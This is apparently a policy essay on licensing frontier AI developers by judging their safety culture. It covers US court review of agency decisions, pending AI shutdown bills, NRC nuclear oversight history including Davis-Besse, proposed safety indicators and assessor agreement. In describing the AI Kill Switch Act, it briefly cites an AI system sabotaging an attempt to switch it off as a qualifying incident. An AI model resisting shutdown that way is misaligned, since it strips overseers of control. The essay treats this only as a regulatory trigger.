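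Mark and Scher's argument for speed is a good one for rules about dangerous-capability tests, which may be obsolete within months. It is weak for a culture condition, because managers who ignore their safety staff look much the same whichever model they are building. The comment period is also the only stage at which Larch, its rivals, its employees and outside researchers can argue about five-week testing before anyone's licence depends on the answer. Congress can speed up the regulator's technical rules and still require comments on how the regulator will judge management.

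### What a judge would look for

The regulator considers Larch's reply, refuses the licence and publishes its reasons, and Larch goes to court. The judge asks whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The main precedent, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), came after the government had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court set that decision aside because, among other faults, officials had not considered simply requiring airbags. It listed four ways an agency can go wrong, each of which might apply to Larch:

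- **It relies on a factor Congress did not intend.** The regulator holds against Larch a speech in which its chief executive mocked the tests.
- **It ignores an important part of the problem.** The refusal does not mention the new software.
- **Its explanation conflicts with the evidence.** The regulator states that Larch dropped some tests, but the logs show that it ran them all.
- **Its conclusion is too implausible to be a matter of expert opinion.** The regulator treats one ordinary resignation as proof of a reckless management.

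A careful regulator can avoid all four. It could write that it accepts Larch's account of the software, but that managers cut the schedule without asking the safety team, and that this shows their priorities. A judge might find the conclusion harsh but would probably uphold it. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Court told judges to be especially deferential when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Larch would reasonably answer that judging managers isn't science, but the judge isn't an expert on AI companies either.

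Larch could also point to the renewal of a rival's licence, since an agency has to explain why it treats similar cases differently. The Constitution adds little to this argument. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one owner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours, and the Court let her claim of irrational treatment go ahead. Mark and Scher think a refused AI developer is very unlikely to win this way, though they advise regulators to document the reasons for each refusal. Larch's chances look even worse after *Engquist v. Oregon* (2008), in which the Court rejected this kind of claim from public employees. It reasoned that employing people involves subjective, individual judgements, and a government lawyer would describe judgements about safety culture the same way.

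If Larch suspects a political motive, it can cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the Supreme Court sent back the decision to ask about citizenship in the census because the official reason was contrived. But judges usually look only at the agency's own record, and the evidence in the census case was exceptional. An official who merely dislikes Larch's managers won't often leave evidence like that.

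Even if Larch wins, the judge will normally return the case to the same regulator, which may refuse again with better reasons. A court can keep an expiring licence in force in the meantime, but only if Larch persuades the judge that it has a good case and that waiting would seriously harm it. Without such an order, winning a year later may be worth little to a company that earns most of its money from each model in the first few months.

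Some fines require a jury trial. The Securities and Exchange Commission used its own in-house judge to fine the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, because the charge closely resembled an old common-law claim and the penalty was meant to punish him. Refusing a licence is probably not a punishment in that sense. Larch could therefore have a stronger claim to a jury if it were fined for deceiving an inspector than if it lost its whole business because it was refused a licence.

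### Decisions that courts will not review

Congress can write a power so broadly that a court has no standard for reviewing how an agency uses it. The Administrative Procedure Act excludes from review decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss anyone whenever he deemed it advisable in the interests of the United States. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the decision under the Act, although they could still hear the employee's constitutional claims.

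The exclusion also applies outside intelligence agencies. Congress let banking regulators set a bank's minimum capital at whatever level they, in their discretion, deem necessary or appropriate. In *FDIC v. Bank of Coushatta* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the bank could not challenge the level in court. A culture condition allowing refusal "whenever the agency deems the developer's leadership inadequate" would invite the same result. Drafters could avoid inviting it by listing grounds for refusal instead.

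The government can also argue that a case concerns national security. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval submarine base when the Navy refused him a security clearance, mainly because of old convictions and a past drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held that a civil service board could not review the refusal. It reasoned that granting a clearance means predicting how someone will behave, and that outsiders without the necessary expertise can't sensibly review that prediction. An inspector who doubts Larch's leaders is also predicting behaviour. If Congress made the condition part of a national security law, the government would probably rely on *Egan*, although that case concerned access to secrets, not permission to do business.

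*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is a better precedent for developers. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects near a naval training area in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The federal appeals court in Washington would not review his judgment of the danger, but it held that Ralls was entitled to know about the proposed action, see the unclassified evidence and reply before he decided. Larch's interview notes are confidential but not classified, so *Ralls* would help Larch obtain at least their substance, provided it had a protected interest.

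Developers have the least procedural protection against export controls, the power the government used in June 2026 to take Anthropic's models off the market. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the main procedural and court review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company stopped this way has no right under that statute to a warning letter or to ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, though it can still bring constitutional claims. A licensing law with a culture condition could easily give developers more protection than they have today, but only if it also stopped officials from switching to export controls to avoid its procedures.

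### A tribunal that hears the evidence again

All of this is judicial review, in which the court checks the regulator's work. A merits appeal goes to a body that can replace the regulator's judgement with its own. Britain has something close to a merits appeal for decisions about people who run financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority can ban anyone it considers not "fit and proper", and the person can take the case to the independent Upper Tribunal. The tribunal hears the witnesses itself and can consider evidence the regulator never saw.

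Rehearing the evidence can change the result. Stuart Forsyth ran a small Scottish insurer for fishing boats, and two regulators accused him of acting without integrity over payments to his wife. In 2021 the tribunal heard the evidence and rejected the accusation. A regulator fined and banned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, over a letter it had received that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million.

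The tribunal could set the amount of Staley's fine, but it has less power over decisions about whether someone is fit. Parliament changed the law in 2012 so that the tribunal must either dismiss a challenge to such a decision or send the decision back with findings that the regulator has to respect. A tribunal like this could not renew the licence, but it could establish that Larch's software did run the same tests, and the regulator would have to reconsider its decision on the basis of that fact.

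That would still be a real improvement on American judicial review for a company that says officials misunderstood what happened. It would help less if everyone agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether they showed poor leadership. The Forsyth and Staley cases were about honesty, which a tribunal can examine by questioning the person accused. A tribunal would find it harder to judge whether a chief executive gives safety enough weight. The process is also slow. The tribunal ruled on Staley's ban about twenty months after the regulator announced it in October 2023. Larch would need permission to keep working while it waited.

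### Why banks seldom appeal

American banks can already appeal judgements about their managers, but they rarely do. Bank examiners grade each bank's management along with factors such as its capital and earnings. In 1994 Congress required the federal banking agencies to let banks appeal serious findings, including these grades, to an official who does not report to the person who made the decision. The agencies also had to set up safeguards against retaliation by examiners.

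In *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015), law professor Julie Hill studied how four agencies ran these appeals. She found that banks rarely appealed and seldom won when they did. The agencies regularly examined thousands of institutions, so one would expect frequent disputes even if examiners were very good at their jobs.

A bank may have innocent reasons not to appeal. Examiners discuss their findings with the bank before finalising them, so they may correct the worst mistakes early. The bank may also decide that a slightly better grade isn't worth the legal fees. But bankers have long said they fear annoying the people who will examine them again next year. Fingleton heard much the same from British nuclear companies.

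If fear and expense put off all but the most confident banks, the few appeals that remain should be unusually strong, and banks should win a good share of them. That they rarely win could mean that examiners are nearly always right. It could equally mean that reviewers inside an agency tend to believe their colleagues, in which case a bank with a strong case has little reason to appeal. We can't tell which explanation is true from the success rate alone.

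The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, proposed in July 2025 to make its appeals process more independent by replacing a committee led by a member of its own board with a separate office. It adopted the change in January 2026. If banks then appeal and win more often, the old system was probably suppressing good cases. However, the agency created a similar office in 2021 and abolished it in 2022 after its leadership changed. Banks may reasonably wonder whether the new office will survive the next change in leadership, so a low number of appeals at first would prove little. An appeals body for AI developers would be safer from abolition if Congress wrote it into the statute.

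An AI regulator would probably learn little from its own appeal statistics, because with five licensed developers it might see only one appeal in several years. It could instead ask outside assessors to re-examine a random sample of its decisions, including favourable ones, without telling them what the inspectors had concluded. This would reveal mistakes even if every company was too afraid to appeal.

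### What the AI bills offer

None of the pending bills would let an official refuse a developer a licence because of its culture. Several would let the government stop a model, but they differ widely on when a court gets involved. The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Before the Secretary of Commerce issues a provisional order, the developer would get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

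Suppose the Secretary serves such an order on Larch on 1 March. Larch has until 11 March to ask for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must then show Larch all the information behind the order, prove that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires by 15 April. If the Secretary replaces it with a final order on 12 April, that order lasts until 11 July, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

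This is generous in that the government bears the burden of proof, must disclose more than *Ralls* requires, and must state in every order what would end it. But the Secretary can pick the hearing officer. No court can review the provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the order expire on 15 April, the text appears to leave Larch with no ordinary way to challenge six weeks of lost business. A federal court in Washington can review a final order, but only under the deferential test from *State Farm*.

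The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not avoid the procedure by citing that risk to impose export controls. They could still try to impose them for a different stated reason, and a judge would then have to decide whether that reason was the real one.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which U.S. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in July, offers much less. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a system after deciding that a serious incident had occurred, such as the system sabotaging an attempt to switch it off. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as denied if five days passed without an answer. The company would have 60 days to petition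 a federal appeals court. The bill requires no warning and sets no expiry date for an order. But the Secretary must find that an incident has already happened, which a court can check more easily than a prediction.

Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order, after a hearing inside the department. *Jarkesy* puts those fines at some legal risk, though defying a shutdown order resembles an old common-law claim less than fraud does. The FRONTIER Act's penalties of up to $10 million a day are at less risk, because the Attorney General would have to seek them in court.

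*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, described a plan to let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, but the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describe it, the case would go to a judge before the government could block a release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

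| Proposal | Before the government acts | When a court can step in | While the company waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | After a final order, which may come 45 days later | The order stays in force unless a judge suspends it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No warning required | On a petition within 60 days | Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not pause the order |
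| Anthropic's draft | The government must persuade a judge | Before any order | The model stays available until the judge rules |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Undecided | On a challenge to a blocked release | Undecided |

Anthropic would obviously benefit from a rule that makes the government go to court first. Under a culture condition, a judge or an independent tribunal would hear the evidence before a refusal took effect, which would delay it by some weeks or months. That delay would add little danger, because the regulator has usually watched Larch for two years by the time an official concludes that its leaders are careless. If a particular model began causing harm by the hour in the meantime, the government could use an emergency order against that model.

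## Replacing judgement with measurable indicators: the US nuclear record

A regulator's impression of a company's leaders is hard for a court to review because nobody can say which facts would have changed it. One response is for the regulator to choose a few measurable indicators, such as the number of overdue safety repairs, and publish the level at which each becomes worrying. It would leave the company's managers alone until an indicator crossed its threshold, and only then use its judgement.

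Each number would be a proxy indicator, a countable stand-in for a quality nobody can measure directly. Ideally it would also be a leading indicator, one that worsens before safety does.

Suppose Larch's regulator had announced that it would inspect any company that cut a planned test period by more than a quarter. Larch would have known that going from eight weeks to five would bring an inspection, and it could have kept the longer period or prepared its evidence about the new software. Any two inspectors would have calculated the same figure. If the regulator had ignored a bigger cut by a rival, Larch could have pointed to the numbers. Indicators would therefore answer much of the critics' case, provided they track what the public cares about.

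Since the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has moved between judging management and measuring performance. Its experience is the best available evidence on whether measurable indicators can replace judgement, although it comes from about a hundred fairly similar reactors rather than a handful of fast-changing AI companies.

### Complaints about grading

For almost 20 years the NRC graded each nuclear plant every 12 to 24 months, and senior officials kept a "watch list" of plants that needed more attention. The industry and others complained that regional offices graded differently and that a bad grade had no clear consequence, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed a subjective process with few specific criteria. It also thought the NRC did too little to ensure plants had competent managers. The NRC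 was therefore under pressure to be less subjective and to examine management more closely, and it has never quite succeeded in doing both.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first tried to replace judgement with measurable indicators in February 1997, with a proposal about whether workers felt free to report safety problems. Companies would have had to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment" with defined features. The NRC would have tracked indicators that together could reveal a worsening trend, and listed the remedies it might impose. It withdrew the plan a year later because virtually everyone who commented opposed a standard approach and wanted the regulator to deal with each case separately (NRC 1998), which suggests that companies that object to vague standards do not always want precise ones.

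The commissioners then had to decide what to do about licensees' managers, and *Proposed Options for Assessing the Performance and Competency of Licensee Management* (Callan, 1998) gave them five options. The NRC's staff, which Callan ran, rated each option on its chance of success, how much early warning it would add, and its "scrutability", or how easily outsiders could examine the reasons for a finding.

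| Option | Cost of setting it up | Chance of success | Early warning | Scrutability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect plants and draw no conclusions about managers | Minimal | High | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 2. Infer the quality of management from ordinary inspections, with better guidance | $0.5 million and 1 staff-year | High | Low | Low |
| 3. Add inspections aimed at signs of poor management | $0.7 million and 11 staff-years | High | Medium | Medium |
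| 4. Write rules on management performance, including safety culture, and inspect against them | $2 million and 14 staff-years | Medium | High | High |
| 5. Write rules on managers' competence and inspect against them | $2.5 million and 16 staff-years | Low | Unknown | High |

The NRC's staff expected that judging culture openly under formal rules would be more transparent than the alternatives, because inspectors would have to document their findings against published expectations. Critics of a culture condition tend to assume the opposite. The staff gave the formal-rule options a lower chance of success, because the rules might not survive the rule-making process and the NRC would need a technical basis it could defend. The NRC's lawyers also foresaw significant legal issues. All these ratings were rough guesses about systems the NRC had never run.

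In June 1998 the commissioners chose the part of option 2 that cost nothing extra. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) records that inspectors could go on inferring the quality of management from ordinary inspections, but that the NRC would stop funding a systematic way to do it. That work might have made the inspectors' judgements consistent. The commissioners also told the staff not to use management performance or competence as an input to leading indicators. The decision was a compromise. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998) shows that the chairman, Shirley Jackson, had wanted better guidance and a report on whether direct indicators of safety culture were possible, while Nils Diaz would have stopped inspectors from drawing any conclusions about managers.

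### Colours instead of grades

The NRC suspended the old grades that September and replaced them in April 2000 with a system of colours, the Reactor Oversight Process. Every quarter, companies report indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. There were 15 indicators in 2006. The NRC gives a colour to each indicator and to each of its inspectors' findings. Green means very little effect on safety, and white, yellow and red mean progressively more. Where it can, the NRC bases a finding's colour on an estimate of how much the fault raised the chance of damage to the reactor's core. It uses the colours to place each plant in one of five columns, which determine how much extra inspection the plant gets. A plant in the last column has to shut down.

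At its best, this made it hard for a company to explain its problems away. When the colours first showed a decline at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the owner blamed isolated occurrences and statistical flukes. Extra inspections found more problems, which led to more inspections, until the owner replaced the plant's senior managers. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a persistent critic of the NRC, counts this as a success. As their supporters promise, the indicators showed officials where to look, and the plant got new leaders without anyone having to rule on the old ones' values.

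### A green plant with a hole in its reactor

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had only green ratings from the start of the new system until March 2002, when workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking water had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the cooling water in, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

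GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains how Davis-Besse stayed green. Leakage was one of the new system's indicators, and the NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. The plant had normally leaked about 0.06 gallons a minute. After a repair in 1999 the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, which was unusual for the plant but so far below the limit that nobody pursued it. The company later calculated that the crack beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, so the indicator could have worked perfectly and still shown green.

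There were other signs. The plant's air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid also clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. Inspectors mentioned all this in several reports before the colour ratings were introduced. From 2000, however, the NRC let inspectors report only issues of more than minor significance. A leak within the limit did not qualify, so inspectors stopped reporting the signs.

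The good rating also meant that fewer people inspected Davis-Besse. The NRC's own review, which UCS quotes, found that officials gave priority to other plants in the region because they thought Davis-Besse was doing well. UCS points out that fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which seemed to confirm that the plant needed few inspections.

Defenders of indicators can rightly reply that the inspectors' judgement failed too. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, about half of them under the old system, when the NRC also thought well of the owner, FirstEnergy. In 1999, when inspectors could still report such things, they called the clogged filters a "distraction to plant personnel" and gave the company credit for trying hard to find the cause. One inspector may have seen photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000, but he later told investigators that he would not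 have thought it important. In March 2001 an inspection team assessed how the company was run and wrongly concluded that the plant identified and resolved its problems properly.

It is unclear whether an inspector of safety culture would have done better. After the discovery, the NRC found that workers had cleaned only as much acid off the lid as the restart schedule allowed, and that the company had spent more than ten years putting off, mainly because of cost, a change that would have made the lid easier to inspect. An inspector doesn't need to know that boric acid corrodes steel to wonder why a company keeps cleaning the same coolers instead of finding the leak. This is a good argument for judging culture, since doing so could reveal carelessness about a danger that no specialist on the site has recognised. But the NRC drew up its list of bad habits after it knew about the hole, and when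 its inspectors saw some of the same behaviour in 1999, they took it for diligence.

GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to assess safety culture at every plant. The NRC refused, partly because such assessments are subjective and partly because it considered management the company's responsibility. Yet after the near-disaster at Davis-Besse, it had kept the plant shut until March 2004, partly because of doubts about the safety culture there, and it required the company to commission an independent assessment every year for the next five years.

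### Culture returns in 2006

The commissioners changed their minds in August 2004, and two years later the NRC added safety culture to its oversight process in roughly the form that supporters of indicators recommend. Inspectors already asked whether each fault had a cause in one of three "cross-cutting" areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and workers' freedom to raise concerns. The NRC now divided these areas into narrower causes, such as decision-making or a lack of resources. If more than three findings in a year had similar causes, and the NRC doubted that the company was dealing with them, it declared a formal issue. If the issue lasted through three six-monthly reviews, the NRC could ask the company to evaluate its own safety culture. Several serious findings could lead the NRC to do its own evaluation.

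Some in the industry objected that this brought back the subjectivity the colours were supposed to remove. Plant managers told GAO they couldn't always see why an inspector had attributed a finding to a particular cause, or what they had to do to clear a formal issue. They had a point, because the count of four findings was objective but depended on someone's judgement that poor decision-making had caused all four.

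In 2011 the NRC adopted a policy statement that listed nine traits of a healthy safety culture. A policy statement sets out what the NRC expects of companies but creates no duty the NRC can enforce, so a company whose leaders lacked all nine traits would not break any rule for that reason alone.

### The decisions of 2026

Congress told the NRC in 2024 to look for savings in its inspections, including the cross-cutting programme, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to cut unnecessary burdens. The staff responded with a paper, SECY-25-0045, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) recorded the commissioners' decision on it in January. The commissioners kept the programme, but inspectors now assign a finding only to one of the three broad areas, not to a narrower cause. The commissioners also told the staff to reconsider how many findings make a pattern, or to propose another objective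 way of identifying one.

If Larch were a nuclear plant, an inspector could once have attributed its shortened tests to how managers made decisions. She would now attribute them to "human performance", which also covers a technician who skips a step in a maintenance manual. Two inspectors are more likely to agree on the broader label, but Larch's directors would learn much less from it about what to change.

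In the same memorandum, the commissioners decided that several white results will no longer move a plant from the second column to the third. White findings that a company discovers itself will also no longer count towards the plant's column, although inspectors will still check that the company has dealt with them.

The commissioners split three to two over the cross-cutting labels. Wright (2025), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, called the programme "too subjective" but voted against the change to broader labels. He noted that no other part of the oversight process captures safety culture, and he wanted the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate it. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, also opposed the change, because he thought the programme gave early signs of decline. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, supported the broader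 labels as a way to make inspectors more objective, but he too wanted the NRC to keep watching for early signs of decline.

Ho Nieh, who has since become the NRC's chairman, went furthest in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025). He advised against even looking for objective ways to evaluate culture, partly because the NRC has few experts in behavioural science. He also remarked that the oversight process "was not designed to be a predictive program". An AI regulator should take that remark seriously, because refusing to renew Larch's licence would be a prediction about its managers.

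A second decision followed in March. The NRC's staff had planned to design better indicators, then drop the inspections these made unnecessary. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reported that the staff had given up a wholesale revision of the indicators because it would bring fewer benefits than they had hoped, and had gone straight to cutting inspections. The commissioners approved changes that, together with earlier ones, are meant to reduce direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. King also proposed ending the separate procedure for verifying companies' indicators and moving its important parts into other inspections.

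Inspectors will also record fewer small faults, because the commissioners changed the test for what counts as more than minor. Weaver expected this to make findings more consistent and to leave fewer green ones in public reports (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Crowell voted for the new test but warned that some problems would now appear only in the companies' own records (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). He repeated a dissenting staff member's concern that such problems could grow unnoticed. The staff had also wanted to abolish the team inspection of how each company finds and fixes its own problems, but Crowell, Weaver and Wright wanted to keep a smaller version every three years.

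There is a respectable case for the cuts. Over 25 years, the annual number of events that could have led to serious accidents fell by about 60 per cent. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have occurred at roughly half the rate of the system's first five years. A company can't easily hide an emergency shutdown, so the improvement is probably real. However, these are industry-wide averages, and Davis-Besse got into trouble while many other plants were doing well.

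### How counting crowds out looking

An indicator system can gradually lose its meaning, starting when officials choose indicators that are easy to count. Between 2001 and 2005, the NRC's inspectors attached cross-cutting causes to 1,890 findings, and they assigned only five of those to the area that covers workers' freedom to raise concerns. Fear of speaking up may really have been that rare, but it is also harder to detect than a badly maintained valve, because a worker who keeps quiet usually leaves no evidence.

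Companies then learn to manage the number. The NRC had set its thresholds so that about 5 per cent of plants would fall outside green on each indicator. Between 2001 and 2005, only 156 of more than 30,000 reports did, or less than 1 per cent. Several plant managers told GAO that they watched the thresholds closely and often acted well before they reached one. A regulator wants this response if the indicator is the number of emergency shutdowns, because the easiest way to improve the figure is to have fewer of them. It is less reassuring if a company can improve the figure without improving safety. At one plant the indicator for the emergency warning system had always been green, but inspectors noted that the system did not always work. Once nearly every plant is green, the regulator also can't use the colour to identify which ones to worry about.

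Finally, inspectors can no longer report everything they see. Each restriction has a sensible reason, since small findings take up time and inspectors disagree about them. But an inspector's passing remark about rusty filters may be the only sign of a problem that the official numbers don't capture. If the regulator removes such remarks as too minor or too subjective, it can no longer tell a safe plant from one whose problems the indicators don't measure.

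The process still involves judgement. In 2010 the NRC gave the Robinson plant in South Carolina a white finding after an emergency generator failed twice, because it thought workers should have found the cause the first time. The cause was a pin that jammed a switch only when it turned upright, and UCS thinks it was unreasonable to expect anyone to spot this. Deciding whether those workers should have noticed the pin takes the same sort of judgement as deciding whether Larch's managers should have consulted their safety team, but the NRC reports its answer to the public as a colour. UCS also reports insiders' accounts of officials who chose a colour according to how many inspectors were free. These accounts deserve some caution because the sources are anonymous and UCS is a critic, but a published threshold would not prevent this practice.

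### Five numbers for an AI developer

An AI regulator would start with much less information than the NRC had. The NRC could base its thresholds on the past performance of about a hundred plants. A regulator that collected five indicators every quarter from five developers would have only 100 figures after a year, and no good idea of what was normal. The NRC can also estimate how much a broken pump raises the chance of a meltdown. Nobody can yet do the same for an overdue security fix at Larch. The first thresholds for AI would therefore be guesses, which is a reason to be careful in deciding what happens when a developer crosses one.

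An indicator could have any of three effects. It could trigger an inquiry, so that officials ask questions but the licence is not yet at risk. It could create a presumption, so that the regulator assumes something is wrong unless the developer shows otherwise. Or it could decide the case, so that the number itself brings the penalty. The bigger the effect, the harder the number should be to manipulate and the closer it should be to the wrong that the regulator wants to prevent. A reasonable scheme might look like this, with thresholds that are only illustrations:

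| Indicator | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports filed on time | One serious incident reported late | Decides a fine; a second late report triggers an inquiry |
| Overdue safety actions | A fix that the developer itself classed as serious is 60 days late | Creates a presumption |
| Test periods cut | A cut of more than a quarter from the published plan | Triggers an inquiry |
| Staff survey results | A fall of ten percentage points in the share of staff who feel able to raise concerns | Triggers an inquiry |
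| Retaliation findings | One final ruling that the developer punished someone for raising a safety concern | Creates a presumption |

Filing an incident report late is itself a breach, so the regulator can fine Larch without deciding what to infer about its leaders from the delay. The obvious way for a company to keep a perfect record is to classify fewer events as incidents or to put off officially discovering them. For the same reason, a regulator should never reward a developer for filing few reports, because a company that reports no incidents may be very safe or may not be looking for them.

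**Overdue safety actions.** If Larch has classed a fix as serious and set its own deadline, the regulator can fairly expect it to explain a long delay. Larch could show, for example, that the fault turned out to be harmless. But a company can have few overdue actions on record and still leave work undone. At Davis-Besse, work orders and later reports indicated that workers had cleaned the reactor lid when they had not finished the job. Employees also didn't always log equipment faults, because whoever found one often had to fix it. Larch could keep its list short by setting generous deadlines, downgrading fixes from serious to routine, or closing them with a memo. An inspector would need to check a sample of the closed and downgraded items.

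**Test periods cut.** This indicator would catch Larch, which cut its test period from eight weeks to five, a reduction of 37.5 per cent. It is also the most ambiguous of the five indicators, because faster software is a good reason for a shorter test. A developer could avoid the threshold by publishing a ten-week plan when it expects to need seven and a half, or by keeping all eight weeks and doing less in each. A cut above the threshold justifies asking for the test logs and the record of the decision, but it shouldn't count against the licence by itself.

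In a November 2003 survey, about 17 per cent of staff and contractors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant said that management cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. The NRC allowed the plant to restart four months later. It is hard to say whether that figure should have worried the agency, so a fall in scores from one year to the next is probably more useful than any pass mark. Even if survey scores tend to move with safety at nuclear plants, they may stop doing so once a licence depends on them. Managers can time the survey for the week after bonuses, and employees who own shares have a reason to give favourable answers. An outside body should run the survey, and a bad result should lead only to questions.

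**Retaliation findings.** A finding of retaliation is the most reliable of the five indicators, because a court or labour agency makes it only after hearing both sides. But findings will be rare. A developer can settle a complaint confidentially, or keep a critic in her job but stop inviting her to meetings, so a clean record is little evidence that it doesn't retaliate. A finding may also concern one bad manager whom the company has since dismissed, so it should create a presumption against granting a licence, which the company can rebut, rather than an automatic refusal.

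Under this scheme Larch would cross one threshold and face an inquiry. The two researchers' departures would not count, although an inspector could ask about them during the inquiry. If she found that managers had overruled the safety team to meet a release date, the regulator would still have to judge how bad that was, without guidance from the five indicators. Larch would therefore have fair warning of when it would face an inquiry, but little idea of what officials would conclude.

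A developer with problems like those at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant might never cross an indicator's threshold. A rule that kept inspectors out until it did would exclude the only people likely to notice the problems. With five developers, the regulator could inspect all of them every year regardless of their indicators, and let inspectors record minor concerns that carry no penalty. Inspecting them all equally often would also make it harder for an official to use inspections to harass a company he disliked.

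## Whether assessors agree, and whether their ratings predict safety

Critics say two inspectors could read Larch's file and reach opposite conclusions. Researchers have measured how often this happens in other industries by sending two assessors to the same place or comparing offices that apply the same rules. Agreement ranges from very good to very poor, depending largely on how the regulator organises the work. There is less evidence on whether ratings of culture predict safety, and it points to a modest link.

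### How to measure agreement

Suppose two inspectors separately assess the same 100 companies and each fails ten of them:

| | Second inspector passes | Second inspector fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First inspector passes** | 84 | 6 |
| **First inspector fails** | 6 | 4 |

They agree about 88 companies, which sounds impressive. But two inspectors who never opened a file, and who each failed ten companies at random, would agree about 82 of them. Both would pass about 81 and both would fail about one. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this, measures how far the inspectors got from chance towards perfect agreement:

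kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These inspectors got only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A company that one inspector failed would probably have passed with the other, which is what Larch fears.

Percentage agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* compares assessments by research nurses with those by nursing homes' own nurses. They agreed 89 per cent of the time about urinary tract infections and 91 per cent of the time about incontinence. But only 8 per cent of residents had an infection, so the nurses could agree often just by saying no, and kappa was 0.45. About 62 per cent of residents were incontinent, and kappa for incontinence was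 0.78.

### Thirty-one standards or several hundred rules

The best evidence against the critics comes from Australian nursing homes. In 1987 Australia began judging homes against 31 broad standards, including whether staff respected residents' dignity and whether the home had a "homelike environment". *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite 1995) describes how the Braithwaites tested the inspectors. John and Valerie Braithwaite had expected such vague standards to produce unreliable ratings, but John later used the results to support his theory of legal certainty.

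For the study, an experienced nurse visited each of about 50 homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" without discussing their ratings. They then compared ratings and could change them. Finally, the home responded to the team's ratings, and the nurse and the team could change their ratings again.

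The nurse and the team agreed about the homelike environment in 88 per cent of homes before discussion and 94 per cent afterwards. When the researchers added up each home's ratings, the reliability coefficient for the totals was 0.93 before discussion and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 would be perfect. The sample contained more problem homes than average, and the two sides agreed about bad ratings as often as good ones, so easy cases don't explain the agreement.

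By 1986, American nursing home inspectors had to check over 500 federal standards, and state rules often brought the total above a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected three studies in which two teams inspected the same nursing homes. In one, state and federal teams found 437 faults between them at 20 homes and agreed on 8 per cent of them. In Tennessee, the second team cited 25 per cent of the regulations that the first had cited. Agreement was highest in New York and Massachusetts, where both teams reported 58 per cent of the faults that either had found.

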